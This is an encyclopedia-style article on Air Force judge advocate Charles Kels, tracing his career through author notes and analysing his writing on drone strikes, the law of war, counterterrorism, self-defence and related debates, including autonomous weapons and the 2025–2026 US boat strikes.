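# Charles Kels: Air Force judge advocate and writer on the law of war

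## Career and legal background

Charles G. Kels, who also signs as Charlie Kels, is an American lawyer who has served as a judge advocate (a uniformed military lawyer) in the US Air Force and its Reserve. Since 2011 he has written about the rules that govern military force, including an essay on drones, a 2012 article on counterterrorism in a Harvard journal, and later posts and op-eds on self-defence and Congress's war powers. He has also written about health law, which he practised for the Air Force in 2018.

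### What a judge advocate does

Judge advocates advise commanders, prosecute and defend service members at courts-martial, and handle the routine legal work of a very large employer, from contracts to medical records. In wartime, they also advise on the use of force. A commander who wants to bomb a warehouse, for example, may ask a judge advocate whether the law allows it, but the commander makes the decision. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a *Houston Law Review* article on self-defence and long wars, treats lawyers' oversight of targeting as pervasive in modern militaries.

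The Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps combines full-time active-duty officers with reservists, as the advocacy group Protect Democracy explains in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026). Reservists usually serve part-time alongside a civilian job, and the government can call them up. Both groups swear the officer's oath to support and defend the Constitution. Protect Democracy derives from this oath the principle that the military serves the nation, not any party or individual leader. The senior uniformed lawyer of the Army, Navy or Air Force holds the title of Judge Advocate General.

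Kels has written about what civilian lawyers owe their clients. In *'Fixer' Unbound* (Just Security, 2019), he criticizes Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal attorney, for volunteering a client's secrets to Congress. He distinguishes attorney-client privilege from the duty of confidentiality, which press coverage had conflated. Privilege is a rule of evidence that matters when someone uses legal process to demand confidential communications. The duty of confidentiality binds the lawyer whether or not anyone has made such a demand, and it can outlast the representation. Kels also insists that a lawyer is never merely a subordinate and must refuse a client who wants help with a crime: "Sometimes the standard of care is to say 'no.'" The essay also distinguishes lawyers who represent a person from those who represent a public institution. Judge advocates who advise commanders belong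 to the second group, since their client is the service.

### The career in author notes

The outline of Kels's career comes from the short notes that outlets print with his articles. The earliest dated note accompanies his drone essay in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, in late 2011. It puts "L'03" after his name, alumni shorthand for the law class of 2003. Opinio Juris, an international-law blog, published his *Guest Post* (2014) on self-defence during armed conflict, and its author page, *Charles Kels*, also has the notes to his later posts. Two more dated notes appear with *Preserving Clinician Discretion Under Health Privacy Regulation* (2018) in The Regulatory Review and on Defense One's page *Charles G. Kels*, which lists his 2019 op-ed on Congress and ending a war.

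The notes on Kels's author pages at Small Wars Journal and The Regulatory Review (both titled *Charles G. Kels*) and at Lawfare and Just Security (both titled *Charles Kels*) are undated.

| Date | Rank and service | Civilian post | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Major, Air Force Reserve | Attorney, Department of Homeland Security | Pennsylvania Gazette |
| July 2014 | Major, Air Force Reserve | Attorney, Department of Homeland Security | Opinio Juris |
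| 2016 | Major, US Air Force | None given | Opinio Juris |
| December 2018 | Lieutenant colonel, US Air Force | None given | The Regulatory Review |
| 2019 | Lieutenant colonel, US Air Force | None given | Defense One |
| Undated | Major, Air Force Reserve | Attorney, Department of Homeland Security | Small Wars Journal |
| Undated | Major, Air Force Reserve | Attorney, Office of Health Affairs, Department of Homeland Security | The Regulatory Review |
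| Undated, before December 2018 | Major, Air Force Reserve | Senior attorney, American Medical Association | Lawfare |
| Undated, probably 2019 or 2023 | Lieutenant colonel, Air Force Reserve | Senior attorney, Department of Homeland Security | Just Security |

Kels was therefore promoted to lieutenant colonel between the 2016 post and December 2018. He probably also moved to active duty, though no outlet states this. The 2016 wording, "major in the U.S. Air Force", could also describe a reservist. But the disclaimer no longer mentions Homeland Security from that point, and by 2018 he was practising health and disability law in the Air Force, which sounds like a full-time job.

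Kels's post at the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, is difficult to date because the Lawfare note that mentions it has no dated article attached. Lawfare began in 2010, and Kels was a major at the time of the note, which places it before December 2018. He could have held the job before, between or after the two dated notes that list him at Homeland Security.

Kels's author note on Just Security, a national security law site, is hard to date because he wrote for the site at least twice, years apart. The Cohen essay appeared in March 2019. The other piece is a reply to the law professor Adil Haque about the Gaza war, which Kreß (2025), in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, dates to 14 November 2023. If the note dates from 2019, Kels was a Homeland Security attorney and a reservist in the same year that Defense One called him simply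 a judge advocate in the Air Force, and such notes are less precise than they look. If it dates from 2023, he had probably returned to the department in the meantime. Author pages can also be out of date. The Regulatory Review's page still lists him as a major, although it includes the 2018 essay, which he signed as a lieutenant colonel.

None of these notes mentions a first degree, a date of commissioning, a unit, a deployment or a teaching post. His last recorded rank is lieutenant colonel, and his present rank is unknown. The notes also do not mention a job advising on air strikes or other operations. He may well have held one, but the notes give no basis for assuming that his essays on targeting draw on such work.

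In November 2023 Kels also wrote a guest post, *Self-Defense Proportionality*, for Lawfire, a blog at Duke University. He is easy to confuse with the blog's host, Charles J. Dunlap Jr., who is also an Air Force lawyer. Dunlap retired as a major general in June 2010 after 34 years in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, including most of the last four as its deputy head, and joined the Duke law faculty a month later, according to the American Security Project's *Maj Gen Charles J. Dunlap, Jr., USAF (Ret)*.

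### Health law

The Regulatory Review lists eight essays by Kels, all on health care or the regulation of professions. Two concern medical privacy and gun violence. Others deal with state licensing boards' exposure to antitrust law, immunity from lawsuits, and doctors' licences in emergencies. In the one closest to military medicine, Kels argues for a national approach to licensing health care providers who work with the armed forces.

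In the 2018 essay, Kels and a psychiatrist respond to the many politicians and patients' families who blame HIPAA, the US health privacy law, for keeping relatives uninformed about a patient's condition. They argue that the law seldom forbids clinicians from talking to relatives. It requires disclosure only to patients or their representatives and to the federal health department, but it permits much more. Clinicians may talk to a patient's family if they infer, using professional judgement, that the patient does not object. If the patient is incapacitated, they may decide that disclosure is in the patient's best interests.

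The authors grant that regulators punish improper disclosure but not excessive silence, so hospitals tend to disclose too little. But they reject the proposal to penalise hospitals for withholding information, which would replace clinicians' judgement with another mandate. They instead recommend clearer guidance on the existing rules. This modest remedy depends on cautious hospital administrators changing their habits without any new penalty.

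Kels writes in a personal capacity. Nearly all the notes include a disclaimer that his views are not those of the Air force or the Defense Department, and the Homeland Security and American Medical Association notes include those employers too. His essays are therefore evidence of one government lawyer's views, not of official US legal positions.

### The law behind the essays

Much of Kels's writing is about which body of law applies to a given use of force. He sets out the main bodies of law in *The Problem of Proportionality*, his reply to Haque in Just Security.

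The law of war, or *jus in bello*, governs conduct once fighting is under way. (Some sources call it the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law.) Three of its principles recur in his work:

- **Necessity** permits the force a side needs to defeat its enemy, provided no other rule forbids it. An army may destroy a bridge that carries enemy supplies. It may not burn down a farm that has no bearing on the fighting.
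- **Distinction** requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. They may shell a barracks but not the school across the road.
- **Proportionality** protects civilians near a lawful target. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander who finds one enemy ammunition truck in a crowded market may have to wait until it drives out of town.

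Commanders apply the proportionality rule before they attack, using the information they have, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Kels stresses that even extensive civilian harm is not automatically excessive, because whether it is excessive depends on how much the attack would achieve. Commanders must also take precautions to avoid mistakes and limit the damage.

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. The United Nations Charter generally prohibits force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Just Security's *Assessing Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* explains that customary law, the rules that arise from states' consistent practice, also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. These terms have different tests in the law of war. In *jus ad bellum*, necessity means that force is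 a last resort, and proportionality compares the scale of the whole response with its defensive purpose. A state whose neighbour has seized a border post may drive out the intruders and hit the units preparing to follow them, but annexing the neighbour's territory would go far beyond defence.

This last kind of proportionality is disputed, and Kels wrote his account of it to argue for one side. He holds that a state may aim to eliminate a threat entirely if the original attack was grave enough. Haque would also weigh the total harm to civilians against the campaign as a whole. *Assessing Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* calls the principle unsettled.

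The law on starting a war is independent of the law on fighting it. Iraq broke the first when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but both Iraq and the coalition that expelled its army still had to spare the other side's civilians and treat captured soldiers as prisoners of war.

The law of war applies only in an armed conflict, which may be international or non-international. An international armed conflict is between states, such as the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina in 1982. A non-international armed conflict is between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups, such as the Colombian government's long war with the FARC guerrillas. A state may not prosecute captured soldiers of an enemy state merely for having fought, but it may try captured rebels under its ordinary criminal law.

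Fighting with an armed group must usually reach a certain intensity before it counts as an armed conflict, so short riots and isolated attacks do not qualify. On the common view, wars between states need no such minimum, and Kels agrees. He faults a committee of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, for trying to apply an intensity test to such wars.

Below that threshold, human rights law sets the limits on lethal force. It lets the police shoot only as a last resort against an immediate threat, so an officer may fire at a gunman who is charging a crowd but not at one who has dropped the weapon and run. Kels calls this a threat-based standard and contrasts it with the status-based standard of war, under which soldiers may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters. If government forces find the commander of an armed group asleep in a house, alone and unarmed,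 they may generally kill him in an armed conflict but have to try to arrest him in peacetime.

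## The 2011 essay on drones, and the question of autonomous weapons

In late September 2011, an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born propagandist for al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula. Kels responded with the essay *Much Ado About Drones* in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*. The online copy has no issue date, but the essay treats the strike as recent news, so it was probably published late that year. The armed drones Kels discusses are aircraft with no crew on board, whose operators fly them and fire their missiles from a distance. He thinks both critics and admirers of drones exaggerate how much these aircraft change war.

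### The argument of the essay

Kels sorts the critics by discipline. Legal scholars expect drones to encourage excessive force. Political scientists worry that a country whose soldiers face no danger will go to war too easily, because its voters have no personal stake. Other social scientists fear that killing through a screen damages the people who do it. Kels finds it ironic that scholars with little love for the military seem to miss the warrior who killed at close range.

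Politicians, by contrast, are very keen on drones. In 2008 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, rebuked the Air Force for its reluctance to adopt them, and a year later the CIA director, Leon Panetta, called them "the only game in town". Kels suspects that politicians like drones because a government can use them without asking the public for any sacrifice, which is the same reason scholars dislike them.

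Kels writes that soldiers see drones as one more tool. Armies have always tried to hit the enemy from beyond his reach, and "the best fight is inherently an unfair one." Objections to this are also old. Medieval knights such as the Chevalier de Bayard executed captured crossbowmen because they thought the weapon cowardly. People often remembered lopsided victories, such as Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, as tragedies as well as triumphs. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO fired cruise missiles from high-altitude bombers, distant ships and submarines. Kels saw the same remoteness, and the same disengaged Western public, when NATO intervened in Libya in 2011.

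These precedents show that killing from a distance is not new. They do less to answer the political scientists, who worry about how often democracies will fight, and Kosovo and Libya tend to support that worry. Kels grants that such fears are "real and worth thinking about". His description of the military as neutral in the dispute also fits poorly with Gates's complaint, since an Air Force reluctant to adopt drones was not neutral.

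Kels worries most about the belief that war can be riskless. In 1862 the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne looked at the Navy's new ironclad ships and imagined machines that would fight wars with hardly an injury to anyone. The worst of the American Civil War followed. Pentagon planners spent the 1990s promising a "revolution in military affairs", and the United States then had to fight two long counterinsurgencies. Kels adds that heavy reliance on drones may lead enemies to think Americans lack the resolve to take casualties. He also expects the technical advantage to be short-lived and imagines an enemy with its own drone fleet. The war in Ukraine, where both armies use drones in great numbers, has since shown how quickly the technology spreads.

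### Koh and the Libya operations

Kels's main example of the gap between scholars and politicians is Harold Koh, a former dean of Yale Law School who became the State Department's legal adviser. In 2011 Koh argued that the Libya operations could continue without Congress's authorisation because they did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president may keep forces in combat without Congress's approval. According to Kels, the argument depended on the minimal risk to American troops. The United States had no troops on the ground, so Libyan forces could not meaningfully exchange fire with American forces.

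Kels says that Koh, as an official, was advocating positions he would probably have condemned as a scholar, when he was a vigilant critic of presidential overreach. Kels does not accuse him of bad faith. He takes the legal objection from Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had also served in government. Goldsmith saw a slippery slope toward a point where a military that fires missiles from drones no longer counts as being in hostilities.

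Kels doesn't interpret the statute, but his account of tactics contains a better argument than the one about Koh's change of heart. If every army tries to shift risk onto its enemy, low risk to one's own side is a sign of fighting well, so it can't also be a sign that no fight is taking place. Under Koh's reasoning, a president would have less need for Congress's approval as the American advantage in weapons grew.

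### The comparative test

Kels argues that a weapon's morality depends on how people use it, unless its makers designed it to inflict gratuitous pain or to target innocent people. For drones, he asks whether each use is "as or more discriminating than the alternative", meaning whether it separates fighters from civilians at least as well as other ways of attacking. An obvious merit of this test is that anyone who objects to a strike because it may kill civilians has to say what the commander should have done instead, and whether that would have killed fewer.

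Kels's test identifies the less harmful of two attacks, but both may be unacceptable. Suppose a commander expects a drone strike on a house to kill four civilians and a ground raid to kill ten. The strike passes the test. If the target is the general directing the enemy's offensive, the strike may well be lawful too. But if he is a part-time courier whom the enemy could replace by the next morning, four civilian deaths may be excessive for such a small gain. The legal rule of proportionality would then prohibit both attacks.

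The law treats these as two separate duties. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article on autonomous weapons, Wood quotes both from Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Kels's test resembles the duty to choose weapons and methods with a view to minimising civilian harm, but it omits the proportionality rule.

It also leaves open what counts as the alternative. Suppose the commander in the hypothetical would never have ordered the raid because it was too dangerous for the troops. Without drones, there would have been no attack that day and no civilian deaths from one. The political scientists have this kind of strike in mind when they say that drones make force too easy to use. A defender of the strike could reply that the target, if left alive, might kill people, but that argument concerns the target's value, which the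 comparative test does not measure.

Kels thought the law involved more than the comparison. The essay is a short piece for alumni, and he included proportionality when he wrote about drones again the following year.

### Later articles on drones

Kels states the proportionality rule briefly in a July 2012 op-ed for *The Washington Times*. The rest of the op-ed is more combative than the *Gazette* essay. He calls human rights lawyers "modern-day Luddites" and credits drones with "unparalleled precision", though he gives no casualty figures. A year earlier he had praised officers for not describing drones as perfect and had called such claims a politician's trap.

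In the op-ed, Kels compares drones with an artillery barrage, a full-scale invasion, and the large assault needed before police could make arrests in a terrorist haven. Almost any drone strike looks restrained beside those alternatives. The comparison is much less favourable if the United States would otherwise have left the target alone.

His longest article on the subject is *Mixed messages on drone strikes* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012). Obama administration officials had begun to give public speeches defending targeted killing, a state's deliberate killing of a chosen individual. Kels welcomes the speeches because customary international law depends partly on the legal reasons states give for their actions. He also reports Koh's statement that the rules on targeting do not depend on the type of weapon, so the same law covers a sniper, a bomber and a drone. Kels considers each of the administration's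 arguments reasonable on its own.

Kels objects that officials said the United States was at war with al-Qaeda but also said that it killed only when a threat was imminent and capture was not feasible. They claimed that internal review gave an American target due process, and some claimed that strikes had killed no civilians. Kels replies that the status-based standard of war requires no imminent threat and no attempt at capture, though soldiers must hold fire if an enemy tries to surrender. He says the president may vet targets as carefully as he likes but should call this policy, not a legal duty. He adds that promises of zero casualties encourage the enemy to use human shields.

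The whole argument assumes an armed conflict with al-Qaeda that extends beyond recognised battlefields, which many human rights lawyers deny. Kels warns that China will cite American practice when it begins its own drone strikes, but he does not address the problem that if Washington declares its extra restrictions optional, China can do the same. *We need clear guidelines for when and how drones can be used* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2012) summarised the article that autumn. Its title sounds like a call for more rules, although Kels had asked officials to promise fewer.

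He made a similar case in *Justice Department Memo Evidences Confusion* (Small Wars Journal, 2013), after NBC News obtained a government paper on killing American citizens abroad. The paper required an "imminent" threat but defined imminence so broadly that no specific attack had to be expected. Kels says the law of war contains no such requirement, since George Washington did not have to wake the Hessian soldiers before he attacked them at Trenton. He thinks the Justice Department brought in a concept that did not belong and then had to distort it to make it fit, and he sympathises with the American Civil Liberties Union's complaint that the word had lost its ordinary meaning.

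One reader, Ned McDonnell, responded by imagining British drones over South Boston blowing up row houses to kill suspected Irish terrorists. He doubted that any legal rationale would persuade the neighbours. He added that a technically legal strike might still be neither right nor wise, whereas Kels's article addresses only the law.

Kels probably also wrote *Why There's Nothing Illegal about CIA Drone Pilots* (Small Wars Journal, 2012). The journal's archive gives no byline, but the piece appeared three days after the op-ed and makes a closely related argument. Critics had argued that CIA drone pilots, as civilians out of uniform, were unlawful fighters whom a foreign court could try for murder. The author replies that the law of war does not forbid civilians to fight, though it does forbid perfidy, which includes pretending to be a civilian to mount an ambush. The CIA therefore could not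 paint a drone in an airline's colours and use the disguise for a sneak attack. Fighters wear uniforms to avoid drawing fire onto nearby civilians, and what an operator wears at CIA headquarters in Virginia does not affect that risk.

This is a good answer to the charge that the pilots break the law of war, but a weaker one to the threat of a murder trial. Civilians who join the fighting generally lack soldiers' immunity from prosecution, even when the law of war does not prohibit what they did.

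### Autonomous weapons

Kels appears to have published nothing on artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. His defence of drones does not show what he would think of such weapons, because a person fires the weapons on the drones he defends. The most automated weapon in the 2011 essay is the fire-and-forget missile, the last item in a history of arms that begins with the fist. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, because the pilot chooses the target that the missile pursues.

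The comparative test is also harder to apply when the weapon selects its own target. A commander planning a drone strike can study a particular house and ask whether a raid would be safer for the family next door. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgement before launch, knowing the area and the type of target but perhaps not which object the weapon will hit.

The legal dispute over autonomous weapons was already under way when Kels was writing about drones. In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a ban, arguing that such weapons could not comply with the law of war. Schmitt replied that the group had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, with whether it is used unlawfully, as a rifle can be. He argued that even a machine that could not tell a civilian from a soldier might be lawful against tanks in an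 empty desert. He thought the same confusion had affected the debate over armed drones.

Wood takes a similar position on today's autonomous weapons, some of which are in use in Ukraine. He argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons, so it cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous ones. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that might mistake heavy construction vehicles for armour. Whether using it near a building site is lawful depends on the danger to civilians, the importance of the enemy tanks and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

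Kels's 2011 essay rests on a similar premise, that the use of a weapon usually matters more than its type. But the two arguments concern different weapons, and their similarity does not mean that Kels supports Wood's conclusion.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require them to. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may let him live. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom essential to human dignity and to humanity in war. They fear that machines would systematically use all the force the law allows, so they want meaningful human control over decisions to kill.

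Evidence of human error does not defeat this argument. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Shany and Shereshevsky can accept that a machine might have done better, since they already grant the point about accuracy. A more serious objection is that a government could program a weapon to hold fire when the law would allow it to shoot. That would save some lives, but the programmers would have made the choice beforehand, without knowing anything about the person the weapon was aimed at.

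The legal basis for Shany and Shereshevsky's proposal is less secure. They find some support for human control in the general principles of the law of war and more in human rights law, which they think could take priority on this question. But in his articles on drones, Kels wants the law of war alone to govern wartime targeting, at least when people carry out the strikes.

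## The 2012 article on counterterrorism and the law of war

In his articles on drones, Kels assumes that the United States was fighting an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. He examines that assumption in *The Perilous Position of the Laws of War* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, December 2012) and argues that the American government and its critics both misuse the law of war.

The Bush administration had called the conflict a "Global War on Terrorism". The Obama administration called it an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces". Obama officials claimed the right to kill or detain enemy fighters wherever the local government was "unable or unwilling" to act, and said that Congress had authorised force without geographical limit. Critics in universities and human rights organisations answered that the law of war applied only on or near real battlefields, and that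 American forces had to follow human rights law elsewhere. Kels quotes a summary of the difference, which is that war allows "kill or capture" while peacetime law demands "capture or kill".

### Classifying the conflict

Governments used to avoid admitting they were at war with rebels, because the admission might give the rebels legitimacy. Kels's example is Abraham Lincoln, who regarded the Confederate army as an "outlaw band" throughout the American Civil War. But if the Union had hanged captured soldiers as traitors, the Confederacy could have hanged Union prisoners in return. The Union therefore gave Confederate troops immunity for acts of war without recognising their cause, a compromise its diplomats and lawyers found awkward to defend. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States openly declared war on a group that had no state, and claimed wartime powers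 to kill and detain.

It was less clear what kind of war this was. In 2005 a CIA drone strike in Pakistan killed Haitham al-Yemeni, an explosives expert. The UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings, asked the US government which rules of international law it thought applied. The Bush administration replied that the United States was in a continuing "international armed conflict" with al-Qaeda.

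Kels says this cannot be correct. Common Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers conflicts "between two or more of the High Contracting Parties", meaning states that have joined the treaties, and al-Qaeda is not a state. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq were international conflicts because the United States was fighting a government in each, which was not true of the wider fight against al-Qaeda. Kels leaves aside a disputed later extension of the rule to wars of national liberation.

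What a government calls a conflict does not determine whether the law of war applies. In 1937 Japan called its invasion of China an "incident" and Chinese soldiers "bandits" to avoid the law of war. The drafters of the 1949 conventions therefore wrote "armed conflict" instead of "war", so that a state could not escape the rules by denying that it was at war.

The remaining category was non-international armed conflict. Common Article 3 sets minimum standards for such conflicts but describes them only as "not of an international character". Jean Pictet, who edited the Red Cross commentary on the conventions, conceded that the negotiators had deliberately left out a definition. They worried that states would reject the treaties if every riot or outbreak of banditry brought international law into their internal affairs. Kels thinks Common Article 3 suits civil wars but fits a worldwide network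 poorly. Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, has a stricter threshold that requires control of territory and excludes riots and sporadic violence, but this threshold applies only to the protocol itself and leaves Common Article 3 unchanged.

In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supplied the missing test when it ruled on a challenge to its jurisdiction by Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb defendant. It held that fighting with or between organised armed groups counts as an armed conflict if it amounts to "protracted armed violence". Two years later the trial judges reduced this to two elements, the intensity of the fighting and the organisation of the parties. A rebel army that obeys its commanders and fights government troops for months meets the test, but three men who bomb a train and then scatter do not, because both elements are absent.

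Al-Qaeda is harder to classify. Its members fought alongside the Taliban in Afghanistan, but it also had cells and affiliates in countries where there was little or no sustained fighting with American forces. The special rapporteur thought the network was too loose to be a party to an armed conflict. The Venice Commission, a group of legal experts who advise the Council of Europe, said that scattered terrorist attacks and the response to them are not an armed conflict, even if the response sometimes involves soldiers.

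The American government relied instead on *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a Supreme Court case in which Osama bin Laden's former driver challenged his trial by a military commission at Guantánamo Bay. The Court ruled for him, partly because the commission violated Common Article 3. Many lawyers concluded that the Court had classified the conflict with al-Qaeda as non-international, though others thought this a misreading. The Obama administration cited the decision when Anwar al-Awlaki's father sued to stop the government from killing his son. The Pentagon's general counsel also cited it in a speech at Oxford six days before Kels's article appeared.

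*Hamdan* is weak support for a drone strike. The Court held that Article 3 protected a prisoner because the conflict was not between states. It did not examine how intense the fighting was or how well al-Qaeda was organised. Kels instead concludes from the case that a government that claims the powers of war must also accept its duties.

He also considers a proposal for a new category, "transnational armed conflict", which would extend the law of war to fights abroad that do not clearly pass the *Tadić* test. He sees its attraction but notes that international law does not recognise it. He rejects the idea that self-defence could serve as a separate set of rules for strikes.

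### The law of war as restraint

Kels argues that officials and critics both treat the law of war as a permission to kill. Officials want it to apply widely because it lets them attack without warning, and critics want it to apply narrowly for the same reason. Kels says the law governs how soldiers fight and does not "enable hostilities". The armed forces teach it as a code of honour that separates soldiers from murderers. They want clear rules because the person who has to follow them may be an eighteen-year-old private under enormous pressure. He says judge advocates prefer to stay well inside the legal limits for the same reason.

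A more recent case supports his view that the law of war restrains armies. Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* examines Israel's campaign to kill those who took part in the Hamas-led massacre of October 2023. The article treats the law of war as plainly applicable but concludes that Israel may not kill someone merely for having taken part. Israel may arrest and try a participant who has left the armed group and is no longer fighting, but the law of war protects him from attack.

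Kels concludes that people who object to targeted killing really object to the use of force. In his view, they are making a *jus ad bellum* argument in *jus in bello* language, and should take it to the politicians who decide whether to fight. He thinks it is dangerous to attack the law of war for being too lenient, because in battle the likely alternative may be no law at all.

Kels does not want wartime rules to apply everywhere, and says that a world governed by them would be "a warzone". But he thinks an arrest-first rule would take away the United States' advantage at long range. He writes that a sniper who may fire only as a last resort could fairly conclude that he may not fire at all.

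### The split between military and human rights lawyers

Judge advocates and human rights lawyers had both opposed the Bush administration's detention policies, but Kels believes they did so for different reasons. Judge advocates objected that the administration claimed the law of war's powers over prisoners while ignoring its obligations. Human rights lawyers, he says, mainly objected to applying the law of war at all. They therefore saw little difference between Bush's war on terror and Obama's war on al-Qaeda, even though Obama's officials promised to follow the rules.

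Kels offers this as his own belief and does not quote judge advocates and human rights lawyers on why they acted. A comment by Gabor Rona, then the international legal director of Human Rights First, supports him only in part. Anderson (2012) published the comment on Lawfare, in *Gabor Rona Also Comments on Mark Mazzetti, The Drone Zone*, five months before the Harvard article. Rona did worry mainly that US drone policy applied the law of war too widely. But he also wanted to preserve that law, and he feared that the United States would apply its rules carelessly and that rulers such as Bashar al-Assad would learn to treat them as disposable.

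### The war-creep objection

Rona called his main worry "war-creep". He argued that a government whose own people face no danger will be tempted to use the relaxed targeting rules of war where the stricter rules of human rights law should apply. He thought American officials were already doing this by stretching the term "associated force", and by stretching the idea of direct participation in hostilities to reach people in Yemen and Somalia. He feared a permanent global war.

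Kels quotes the objection and accepts that it describes a real danger. He answers that the law of war is not a licence, and that critics should challenge the decision to use force. This argument works against someone who accepts that an armed conflict exists and still condemns every targeted killing within it, but not against Rona, who disputes whether the law of war applies.

Suppose a government invites American troops to help it catch a criminal gang. Because they were invited, the troops do not violate the country's sovereignty, so a critic has no *jus ad bellum* complaint. But the gang is too small, and the violence too slight, for this to be an armed conflict. If the troops shoot a sleeping gang member they could have arrested, they violate human rights law. The critic's objection to that killing is unrelated to the decision to send troops.

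Kels's claim that the law of war does not license violence is also in tension with his defence of soldiers' immunity from prosecution, which covers killings that could be murder in peacetime. He warns that applying peacetime rules would undercut this immunity, and so concedes that much depends on whether an armed conflict exists.

### The Pentagon's policy

Kels also argues that the armed forces care less about legal thresholds than scholars do. He cites a 2006 Pentagon directive, *DoD Law of War Program*, which required personnel to follow the law of war in armed conflicts, "however such conflicts are characterized, and in all other military operations". The military once called missions below the level of war "military operations other than war". Kels says that commanders often set stricter rules for these missions for strategic reasons, not because the law required it. His critics think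 human rights law did require more restraint.

The directive makes sense as a minimum standard. Soldiers who guard a food convoy in a country at peace should not fire into a crowd or abuse a captive, whether or not lawyers have classified the mission. But the directive does not allow them to shoot a known gang member on sight. A government cannot acquire wartime authority to kill by promising to follow wartime rules. The directive's reporting rule reflects this difference by covering conduct outside war that would have violated the law of war if it had occurred in an armed conflict.

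Kels had drawn a similar distinction a few months earlier, when he told Obama officials to describe their extra limits on drone strikes as policy instead of law. Following the law of war outside armed conflict is also a policy decision.

The 2006 directive is no longer in force, but its July 2020 replacement appears to be. The Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists the 2020 version, as does the Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures*, a June 2026 memorandum issued under the Pentagon's new name. The 2020 version still requires full compliance with the law of war in every armed conflict. Its wording is looser for other operations, in which personnel are to act consistently with the law's fundamental principles and rules.

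VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces the policy to 1974, when the Pentagon set up a system of training, reporting and investigation in response to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam. Kels relies heavily on the training. He says a properly trained military will obey the law of war whatever the operation is called. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2012. An opinion article in Military Times (2025) criticises the Army for making law of war training optional and leaving the choice to junior commanders.

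### The boat strikes

The dispute has since moved from al-Qaeda to drug smuggling. In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs for terrorist groups. The administration claims that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict. In *United States*, UN human rights experts Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026) state that the strikes had hit at least 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people by September 2026. Ceder (2026) reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that another strike killed six people on 30 November 2026.

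Saul and colleagues make the argument that Kels recommends to critics, that the United States has no right to use force in self-defence because the cartels have not attacked it. They also make the argument he tries to set aside, that no armed conflict exists because there is no combat between two sides, and "calling it war does not make it one." They conclude that human rights law applies and that the United States should have intercepted the boats, as it has indicated it could have done. The Pentagon has trouble dismissing this argument as a human rights lawyer's preference because, as an article in Just Security points out, its own law of war manual uses the tests of intensity and organisation.

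This time many military lawyers side with the critics. In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, a follow-up strike killed survivors, reportedly after an order to kill everyone. According to Marine Corps Times (2025), a group of former judge advocates said that such orders, if the reports were true, were "war crimes, murder, or both". Killing the survivors would be illegal even if the administration were right about the armed conflict, which supports Kels's view of the law of war as a restraint. But Geoffrey Corn and Ken Watkin, both former military lawyers, argue in War on the Rocks that the underlying fault was that the administration invalidly claimed wartime authority. If the United States had treated the boat as a police matter, they write, there would have been no first strike. Human rights law protected everyone on board, but the law of war protected only the survivors of that strike.

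## Self-defence, first strikes and Congress's war powers

### Naked self-defence

The Harvard article also discusses a theory that would let a state attack terrorists without deciding whether it is in an armed conflict. Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, called it "naked" self-defence. On this theory, the right of self-defence both justifies the strike and sets the rules for it. Kels notes that supporters pointed to Harold Koh's remark that a state might be in an armed conflict "or in legitimate self-defense", as if these were alternatives.

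Geoffrey Corn explains the appeal of naked self-defence in *Self-defense Targeting*. The United States was killing al-Qaeda members in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan in ways that peacetime rules forbid, but it was hard to establish that an armed conflict existed there. Naked self-defence seemed to avoid both difficulties. Corn argues, however, that it answers only one of the two legal questions about such an operation. When American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, self-defence could explain why they had the right to enter the country, but not whether they could shoot him on sight or had to try to arrest him.

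Suppose an armed group with a clear chain of command is planning attacks on the United States, and the country where it is based invites American forces to stop the group. The two sides have never fought. An American aircraft bombs the house where the group's leader is asleep, although the local police could have arrested him. The crew do not check who lives next door, and the bomb kills nine neighbours. The group does not fire back. The tests of *jus ad bellum* cover the president's decision to use force, but not how carefully the crew must check the houses nearby.

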